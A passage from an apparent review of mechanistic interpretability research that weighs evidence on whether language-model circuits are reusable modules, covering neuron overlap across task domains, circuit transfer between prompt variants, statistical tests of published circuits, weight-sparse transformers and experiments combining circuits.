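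Both methods are meant to estimate the effect of patching each part. We can't tell from a list of top-scoring parts which estimate is closer to the true effect, and some of the apparent reuse between tasks may only reflect one method's tendency to select the same parts every time. The contrast between components and neurons is more reliable because it appears with both methods. It also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zero.

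### Separate neurons for four domains

Han and colleagues tested larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. They grouped these by the brain network each should engage in people. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and short Python programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object would float, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone would feel after losing a competition.

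They used attribution patching on pairs of prompts that differed in one important detail, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They added up each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task and kept the top 0.1% of the model's neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. Chance would give about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains shared about 60 times as many neurons as random sets would. These overlaps mean that two tasks from the same domain shared about 23% of their neurons, and two from different domains shared about 6%.

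To test cause and effect, Han and colleagues ablated the neurons they had found for one task while the model did another. They used counterfactual ablation, replacing the neurons' values with those from the altered version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost after ablating neurons from the same domain | Accuracy lost after ablating neurons from other domains |
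|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 3.7 points |

The separation is clearest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy lost wasn't statistically significant. The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks from the same domain. Some of those pairs consist of nearly identical tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words.

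The domains do, however, reflect a pattern in the neurons themselves. When the researchers had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlap between the tasks' neurons, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. Near-duplicate tasks alone probably don't explain this result, because arithmetic, logic and code would then tend to form separate groups.

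Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, so Han and colleagues repeated the sorting with four measures of how similar the prompts were. Sentence meaning scored 0.39, word meaning 0.36, and shared vocabulary 0.12. The input token embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, scored 0.04. The overlap between neurons therefore reflects more than the wording of the prompts. But adjusting for sentence meaning weakened the link between domain and neuron overlap much more than any of the other adjustments did, so meaning probably explains part of the link.

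These controls don't cover the answers. The researchers measured attribution only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model responds, so neurons that promote numbers, for example, could be important for many arithmetic tasks without doing any arithmetic. Prompt format could matter too. Seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones start with two solved examples, which may help explain why physical reasoning overlapped most with other domains.

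In another control, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the others. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to about 1.6. If the prompts or the method had created the four groups, those groups should have appeared in GPT-2 too. A model would plausibly have no organised set of neurons for tasks it can't do, though GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, age and training.

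### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Most of the difference comes from the unit of analysis, because tasks that share an MLP block may use different neurons inside it. When Li and Subramani looked at neurons, they found low overlap and large specificity gaps, as Han and colleagues did.

An earlier survey shows that tasks can use the same MLP blocks but connect them differently. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 85% of the model's performance. Every circuit contained every MLP block, yet the median overlap between two tasks' connections was 0.11. Removing the connections that all the tasks shared shrank the circuits by at least half, but the median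 overlap fell only to 0.10.

In that survey, overlap was highest between tasks that obviously resemble each other, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital (0.43). Overlap among the names task, the coloured-objects task and a task about which object is in which box averaged 0.27, well below the 0.78 that Merullo and colleagues reported for heads in GPT-2.

The number of parts in a circuit makes a difference as well. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons:

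| Share of neurons in each set | Expected by chance | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

The domains differ less as the sets get larger. Li and Subramani found something similar. Their EAP-IG specificity gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they took the top 30% of each prompt's neurons instead of the top 10%. The parts with the strongest effects seem to be the most specialised, and the weaker ones included at a looser threshold are more often useful for all tasks.

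If so, the components of a very small circuit should also be specific to its task. Li and Subramani found this for addition in most of their models when they kept only the top 1% of components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence from Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers switched off random groups of attention heads, measured accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. Removing as few as five of the heads that mattered most for a skill, such as mathematics or programming, reduced performance on it by up to 60% and mostly preserved performance on unrelated tasks.

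Bair and colleagues also found "universal heads", whose removal damaged many tasks at once. A model can therefore contain both specialised and general-purpose heads, and a circuit that includes both will look general when a researcher removes the whole circuit. The specialised heads weren't complete circuits, though, because the model did badly when the researchers kept them and removed most of the others.

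The type of ablation affects the size of the damage more than its pattern across tasks. Li and Subramani set activations to zero, while Han and colleagues used values that push the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating neurons from other formal reasoning tasks lowered the score on a formal task by 32.9 points with Han and colleagues' method and by 6.2 points with zeros. The domains remained distinct with either method, so the choice of ablation can't explain why the two studies appear to conflict.

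Model size might explain some of the remaining difference. In Han and colleagues' models, pairs of formal reasoning tasks overlapped by 14.2% on average. Addition and Boolean expressions are such a pair, but the sizes of Li and Subramani's circuits in Llama-3.2-3B imply that the two can't overlap by more than about 8%. However, the smaller models also got only 57% to 88% of Boolean expressions right, where guessing would get 50%, and the GPT-2 control suggests that shared neurons appear only once a model can do the tasks. Running one method on the same tasks across the full range of model sizes would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

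The two studies combined examples differently, and this difference matters most for prediction. Han and colleagues added up scores over a whole task, so a neuron that strongly affects the output on a third of the prompts can reach the top 0.1% even if it does nothing on the others. Li and Subramani required a part to rank highly on at least half of the prompts, and few neurons did.

Both results can be true. A model could have a stable group of neurons for arithmetic and use different neurons within it for different numbers, as Llama's adder does with neurons that respond to particular remainders. Knowing the group would let us predict that damaging it would harm arithmetic more than grammar. To predict the model's answer to a particular sum, we would also need to know which neurons in the group respond to that sum and what each one contributes.

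### Modules, or parts that every task needs?

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, where about three would be expected by chance, and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani offer two explanations for such sharing.

The first explanation is that the shared parts do work a model needs for any text. MLP blocks may turn tokens into a more useful form, store knowledge or adjust information about position. One of the 17 heads attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, which fits this explanation well.

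The second explanation is that the model learned general operations in training, such as retrieving an item or linking it to a label, and uses them for many tasks. One of the other two heads could be an example. It gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, concentrating on digits in sums, true and false values in Boolean expressions, and names in the Mary-and-John task. The head seems to find the items that matter, but its attention pattern doesn't show what it does with them, and Li and Subramani didn't test this.

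Ablation cannot easily distinguish infrastructure from a widely used module, because removing either would harm many tasks. For example, *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the heads most responsible for translation also made models worse at judging whether sentences were acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions. Removing random heads from the same layers did less harm. Translation and these other tasks may share an operation, or the heads may be important for handling language in general.

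A better test is to run one task's circuit on another task with everything else disabled, as Lan and colleagues did with sequences and Hanna and colleagues did for all ten of their tasks. With circuits made of connections, the median circuit for a language task reproduced 11% of the model's performance on another language task. Between language tasks and tasks that needed facts or reasoning, the median was only 1% or 5%, depending on the direction. With circuits made of whole components or neurons, the language tasks formed a clearer group. This suggests some reuse within each type of task, but most circuits did other tasks very badly. If all ten tasks mainly needed the same few modules, their circuits should have performed much better on each other's tasks.

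Han and colleagues' results are better evidence for modules than the overlap between components. Ablating neurons from one domain left most performance in the others intact, so the groups are separable in a way that the 17 shared components aren't. But a group of neurons for "formal reasoning" is much broader than the steps a researcher would want in a catalogue, such as adding two numbers or finding a country's capital. It might contain reusable steps, or just unrelated neurons that happen to be useful for similar text.

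The same heads may behave differently in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which points in a small network had arrows between them, then asked whether the arrow in one of the first two facts was present. They changed an early activation in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B to make each model act as if it had been asked about the other one. Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed.

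Two later heads switched as well. After the change, they responded mainly to the second fact, even though the written question was about the first. In Gemma, the second fact's share of their response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other. Whether these heads do the same job in both tasks depends on how abstractly we describe the job. In both tasks they respond to whichever fact the question is about, but the narrower description "reading the first fact" would be wrong for the second task.

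Mohapatra and Bassett also tested whether one head affects another in the same way in both tasks. For each task, they estimated how a later head responds to changes in an earlier one. Using the task's own estimate instead of an average of the two reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. In Qwen, a single description of the connection therefore worked almost as well as a separate one for each task. In Gemma, a researcher would need to know which task the model was doing, and this kind of dependence on context makes a catalogue of modules longer.

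There is also evidence that tasks can share a general plan without sharing many parts. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared six kinds of instruction-following in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Only a small fraction of the most important heads and neurons were shared by all or most of the tasks. Yet each task involved the same three stages, in which some parts provided a signal, others collected it, and others acted on it. A researcher who knew this plan would know what kinds of parts to look for in a new task, but would still have to find them.

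## How far a circuit depends on the prompts, the method and the chosen parts

A catalogue of modules is only useful if its entries stay the same when researchers choose different prompts, use a different method or divide the model into different parts. Otherwise, two teams could study the same model, produce different catalogues and have no way to tell which one to trust on a new input.

Circuits change with the prompts, the method and the chosen parts, often by a lot. The new circuit may work differently, or it may do the same job with different parts. Only a circuit that works differently needs a new entry, but a list of parts may not show which has happened.

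### Several circuits for one task

To find a circuit, researchers usually collect several hundred prompts for a task, score every connection on each prompt, and average the scores. Averaging assumes the model handles all the prompts the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when that assumption is false.

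One study mixed prompts from two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handles differently, addition and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ask what box D contains. The study measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every connection ablated. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

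A single circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks had faithfulness scores of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as those of each task's own circuit. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. A circuit can therefore be very faithful and still contain two mechanisms.

The researchers then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. For example, one variant of the Mary-and-John task had three people instead of two, and another had letters instead of names. They found a separate circuit for each variant, made up of the top 5% of connections, and tested whether it also worked on other variants.

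Suppose variant B's own circuit scores 0.90 on B's test prompts, and variant A's circuit scores 0.80 on the same prompts. If this shortfall of 0.10 is larger than expected from the random choice of test prompts, A's circuit fails to transfer to B. The same test was also run from B to A. The table combines the results from GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
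|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (Mary and John) | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total of 43 out of 136 is a poor estimate of how often circuits transfer in general, because it mostly reflects entity binding, where many variants differ only in which item the question asks about. Even so, in Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In contrast, every pair of copying variants transferred both ways.

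Even a small shortfall can count as a failure to transfer, because it only has to exceed chance variation. The researchers estimated that variation by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't account for how much a circuit changes when someone finds it again from new prompts.

In Llama, a circuit for sums with three numbers also worked for sums with two, but the reverse wasn't true. Such one-way transfer is less of a problem for a catalogue of circuits than failure in both directions, because a researcher could keep the broader circuit and drop the narrower one, provided she had tested the harder sums.

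Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by mechanism before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they find the connections that account for 99% of the total attribution score. They compress each prompt's pattern of connections to 20 numbers, use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts, and find one circuit per group.

The grouping method separated different tasks cleanly. In GPT-2 Small, it sorted a mixture of name and copying prompts into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The results within tasks were weaker, even though the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to make. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, the groups mostly matched the variants. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently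 better than random grouping.

The method doesn't yet include a way to assign a new prompt to a group, so we can't use it to choose which circuit to base a prediction on.

### The name circuit on other prompts

The Mary-and-John circuit did badly in these tests, with only 3 of 21 pairs transferring both ways. Even the original circuit's score depends on the order of the names in the prompt. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% combines both orders, but *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that the circuit scores systematically higher when the repeated name comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

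The score also rises with the number of prompts averaged for mean ablation. Averaging over only about four prompts reproduces the 87%. The suggested explanation is that averages over so few prompts are noisy and push the model towards particular wrong names, while averages over many prompts only remove information.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other studies of this task. One found that the circuit can fail systematically on certain kinds of ordinary input. The other, by Franco and colleagues, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into families that depended on the sentence template. A mover head could keep its overall role while carrying entirely different signals in different templates. A catalogue could therefore have one entry for "heads that copy the right name" but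 might need several to explain how those heads find the name.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that many differences between circuits are an illusion. They changed the prompts in a way that shouldn't affect how the model does the task, then checked whether the circuits changed.

The task was to copy a sequence. Each prompt had five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and the first five again, so the correct next word was the target. The researchers divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training data. Four conditions each drew all their words from a single band, and a fifth drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers found 75 circuits, using five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and three fresh sets of prompts per condition.

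ACDC automatically goes through a model's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits it found for different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. But circuits from different sets of prompts in the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency.

The researchers count circuits as the same mechanism if they meet three conditions, however little they overlap:

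1. They work on each other's prompts.
2. The connections found only for one band don't help that band much more than others.
3. The activations they produce are interchangeable between bands.

For the second condition, they started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one. In Pythia-1.4B, adding these connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where they were found and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band.

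The model may have several routes for the same information. If so, ACDC can remove one without much harm as long as another remains, and small differences between prompts may decide which one it keeps. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

To test the third condition, the researchers swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the same four models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, about as often as with swaps within a band. The swaps worked best late in the model, at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the activation may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the models represent answers similarly across bands, but it is weaker evidence about how they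 find those answers. The models' predictions also settled in later layers for rare words than for common ones.

The method can detect when a model uses different parts for different rules. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for one rule and MLP blocks for the other. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

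A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task. One of the five models did about two percentage points better on the band where the researchers had found its circuit.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words, while Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the position of the item or the structure of the sentence. A model could quite plausibly copy rare and common words in the same way but find the first and eighth items in a list differently. Rai and colleagues also cite earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding, where circuit studies had found only one.

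Rai and colleagues would probably interpret one-way transfer differently from Bayat Makou and colleagues. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words got 92% of prompts with more common words right, but circuits found with more common words got only 72% of prompts with rarer words right. Under Rai and colleagues' test, this might well have counted as one-way transfer and possible evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits found with rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits found with more common words. Some of the 86 one-way results could have a similar explanation.

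Both studies show that overlap can't establish whether two circuits do the same job. In Rai and colleagues' tests, circuit pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 between Pythia circuits that seem to do the same job. The median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap didn't distinguish these two groups.

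A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections researchers keep when they run it. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection from any component that had at least one selected. For the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher with the second approach, and the gap was largest in the largest model. Many studies, including Lan and colleagues' test of whether sequence circuits can do each other's tasks, keep whole components. Some of the circuits' success in these studies may have come from connections that aren't part of the shared mechanism.

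### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues took six circuits from earlier work and ran three strict tests on each:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** after they remove the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's. Any relation means that some information about the task is still getting through.
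- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names (Mary and John) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
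| Later years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two hand-built circuits are useful controls because the researchers knew exactly which connections those models needed. The induction and documentation circuits come from toy transformers. Only the names and years circuits come from GPT-2 Small, and both failed every test.

Despite these failures, the names and years circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the names circuit and about half of those in the years circuit with little effect on faithfulness. If half the parts in a circuit are unnecessary, finding some of its parts in another task's circuit is poor evidence of reuse.

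Oddly, removing either GPT-2 circuit with counterfactual ablation did more damage than removing the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Several explanations for one network

A better test might rule out bad circuits and still leave more than one good circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

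There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they aren't both 1 (NAND). Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and return 1 if either check passes.

It can also be unclear which operation a neuron performs. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if she counts only those above 1.5. Her choice has to fit with what the neighbouring neurons do, but this often leaves many possibilities.

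In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input when run alone. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations. They also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for its steps in the network, using the same kind of swaps that Feucht and colleagues used to find the adder in Llama. They tested only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

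When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the smallest circuit didn't single one out either.

Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though there was no significant change beyond four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do far more tasks with limited space. But Bayat Makou and colleagues see their own results as evidence that the problem persists in models with over a billion parameters.

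Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if each one is useful for prediction or control. For XOR, it makes no difference to prediction, because every explanation gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs. In a language model, two circuits might give the same answers on a thousand prompts about Mary and John but different answers on sentences with three people. A researcher who has found several good circuits could use such differences to choose her next test, but a researcher who has found only one may not realise that sentences with three people need testing.

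### Looking for better parts

Some of this ambiguity may arise because heads and neurons are the wrong units for describing a circuit. If a neuron does several unrelated things, we can't tell from its place in a circuit which of them the task depends on.

Sparse features are the most common alternative to neurons, and they gave much smaller circuits in Li and Subramani's survey. But they lose some of the original computation, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random starting points as a known problem with sparse autoencoders. Two researchers could therefore get different features, and so different circuits, from the same model.

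In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron in such a model can have only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

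Researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that was equally good at predicting code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched both models for the smallest circuit that could still do it. On average, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the ordinary model's. Removing these circuits from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

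One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. In an early MLP block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

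The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The task uses nine of them, and the other 32 are presumably used for other kinds of text. With so few connections, a researcher could follow each one to see where else the model uses these parts, which would be a much more direct way to study reuse than comparing lists. However, small circuits alone don't show that tasks share modules, because a model could have a separate small circuit for every task.

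Gao and colleagues also made a successful prediction from a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the earlier text. If the average is high enough, the model treats the list as nested. A long list dilutes the average, so they predicted that the model would start to leave out the second closing bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Many people would have guessed that longer lists are harder, but the circuit also let the researchers predict which mistake the model would make and why.

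Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple to interpret by hand, and each took about a day of work. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To try to get around these limits, they trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate to and from an existing model's activations, but the results are preliminary.

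Researchers can also treat individual weights as the parts of a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role on their own, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. In an ordinary model, the same weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each.

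Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this problem without training a new language model. It splits an existing model's weights into a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. A piece that the model needs for several tasks would be a good candidate for a module. Researchers would still need to test its role in each task, and the decomposition depends on what they count as simple.

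## Experiments that combine circuits to do new tasks

If circuits are modules, combining two of them should produce the combined behaviour. Combining circuits tests the counting argument quite directly, because a short catalogue is only useful if the circuits in it still work in combinations that nobody has traced.

Researchers have tried combining circuits in two main ways. Some switch on the parts of two circuits at once and check what the resulting network can do. Others take the result of one operation inside a model and pass it to the next.

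### Joining two circuits by union

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. It learned ten operations, each with its own name in the prompt. Four of them take two strings and join them or delete one. The other six take a single string:

| Operation | Output for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
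| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

They found a circuit for each operation by training a mask, which has one entry for every number that the attention and MLP blocks output. An entry of 1 keeps the number the model computes, and an entry of 0 replaces it with its average over prompts for that operation. Training minimises

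(difference between the circuit's output and the full model's) + λ · (number of entries kept)

where a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Gradient descent can't adjust entries that are only ever 0 or 1, so they start in between and the method gradually forces them to one or the other. As a check, the researchers used transformers whose weights came from compiling known programs, and the method recovered the true circuits exactly.

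Faithfulness here is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Every single-string circuit scored above 0.94 on its own task. A circuit's score on another task can be misleadingly high, because two operations often produce the same token in the same position. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task over the whole output, but only 0.01 on the tokens where copying and swapping give different answers.

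Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Random circuits the size of those for copy and repeat would have an index of about 0.09, so the overlap is greater than chance. But overlap again predicted function poorly. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more than most, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet did worse than other circuits on tasks that weren't their own.

Mondorf and colleagues joined two circuits by keeping every entry that either circuit's mask kept. They set every other entry to its average on the first circuit's task, so the order of the circuits matters. The table shows how often each network produced exactly the right string.

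| Circuit left running | Copy | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% |
| Echo | 83% | 93% |
| Repeat joined with reverse | 80% | 78% |
| Reverse joined with echo | 54% | 6% |

Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the echo task alone, but their union got 78% of echo prompts right. The union of the reverse and echo circuits got only 6% of echo prompts right, even though it contains the whole echo circuit. It could still do the reverse task, with 80% accuracy compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. Similarly, combining the swap and repeat circuits lowered accuracy on swap from 94% to 84% and on repeat from 86% to zero.

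In both failures, the combined circuit performed the first operation but not the second. This may be because the averages taken over "reverse" prompts still contain the information that the task is to reverse. Joining the same circuits in the opposite order would test this.

The 78% result is also weaker evidence for modules than it looks. Repeating and reversing A B C D gives D C B A D C B A, which is unrelated to echoing, so the union didn't combine the two operations. The prompt named the echo operation, and the full model echoes almost perfectly, so joining two circuits may have restored enough of the model for it to echo. Adding an equal number of random entries to the repeat circuit would be a useful comparison.

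*CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) gives two reasons why simple unions fail. Wei and colleagues worked with HuBERT, a speech model, and 39 circuits that each detect one English vowel or consonant. Some circuits used 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the union of a small circuit and a large one behaved like the large one. Also, a weight that one circuit depends on can harm another. They therefore rescaled the circuits and merged them one weight matrix at a time, undoing any merge that noticeably hurt a circuit.

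The merged system transcribed two-sound syllables with 64.8% accuracy, compared with 66.0% when the circuits shared nothing. This shows that many circuits can share parts with little loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence about composition, because the system puts the syllable together outside the circuits. One circuit determines whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and the system fills in the two detected sounds.

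### Small models that learn to reuse a procedure

A union combines circuits that the model never had to use together in training. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a small transformer whose training did require new combinations. Each prompt defines some symbols as colours and shows what a function does to them. Suppose A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and the example is "B S D = pink blue pink". The question is "A S B". The function S gives the colour of the third token, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

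The definitions change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise what S means. On 2,000 test prompts with new combinations of symbols and functions, it was right 94% of the time. Its circuit has three steps:

1. In the example, each colour on the right picks up the position of its symbol on the left. "Pink blue pink" becomes third, first, third.
2. Each colour that the question needs picks up its symbol's position in the question. Red is now first and blue is third.
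3. The model goes through the list from the first step and outputs the colour attached to each position.

Tang and colleagues found that linear probes on the model's activations identified the function no better than chance. The model seems to have one procedure that works for every function of this kind, rather than a module for each. If so, a catalogue of circuits would need only one entry for the whole family, which is fewer than the counting argument assumes.

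Knowing the circuit let the researchers edit the model in a predictable way. They swapped the position signals for A and B, which they expected to make the model look for red instead of blue. The main output head shifted its attention as expected, and a random shuffle of positions had no such effect. The answers changed less than the attention did. Accuracy fell only to 76%, probably because other heads do the same job and the edit didn't redirect them.

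The procedure also depends on the function symbol coming second, as it always did in training. Moving the symbol to the front, as in "S A B", reduced accuracy to chance. Describing the procedure in a catalogue as "applies a function to two arguments" would therefore have led to the wrong prediction.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, tried moving a circuit from one model to another. They first trained small models to add and worked out how the models handle carries. A column that sums to 10 or more produces a carry, and one that sums to 8 or less doesn't. If a column sums to 9, whether it carries depends on the columns to its right. The models distinguish these three cases and work out whether the 9s carry before writing the first digit, which is how they can get 555 + 448 = 1003 right. Ablation and patching experiments supported this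 account. The best models made fewer than ten errors in a million sums.

The researchers then copied the weights of an accurate addition model into a larger, untrained one, and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the 14 models they started this way soon did both operations well. One model they examined closely used 96 nodes (a node is a head or MLP block at one token position), and 48 of these came from the addition model. The table shows how many of the 48 the model used for each kind of question.

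| Question | Inserted nodes in use |
|---|---|
| Addition | 42 (88%) |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 (83%) |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 (60%) |

This is extensive reuse of parts, but their functions changed. Typically, a node that had computed the last digit of a column's sum learned to compute two differences as well. Given 7 and 3, it produced 0 for the sum, 4 for 7 − 3 and 6 for 3 − 7 (with a borrow), and later parts of the model selected one.

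Keeping the adder fixed worked badly. When Quirke and colleagues reset the inserted heads and MLP blocks to their original weights every 100 steps, a six-digit model made 3,120 subtraction errors per million. The six-digit models whose inserted weights could change made at most five. When they reset only the heads, the model made eight errors per million.

Models that learned addition and subtraction from scratch, without the inserted adder, also ended up using the same nodes for both. So training tends to produce shared nodes for similar operations, at least in models this small, but it can keep adjusting those nodes. A module in the sense of the counting argument would have to work in a new task without being adjusted. Larger models may share less. Baeumel and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons for addition and subtraction in Llama.

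### Searching for shared modules in language models

Experiments on general language models have often compared the parts of circuits without running the circuits together. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They joined a circuit for addition and subtraction with one for multiplication and division, and compared the result with a circuit for the two-step problems. The joined circuit and the two-step circuit shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring connections, while the two original circuits shared only 51.

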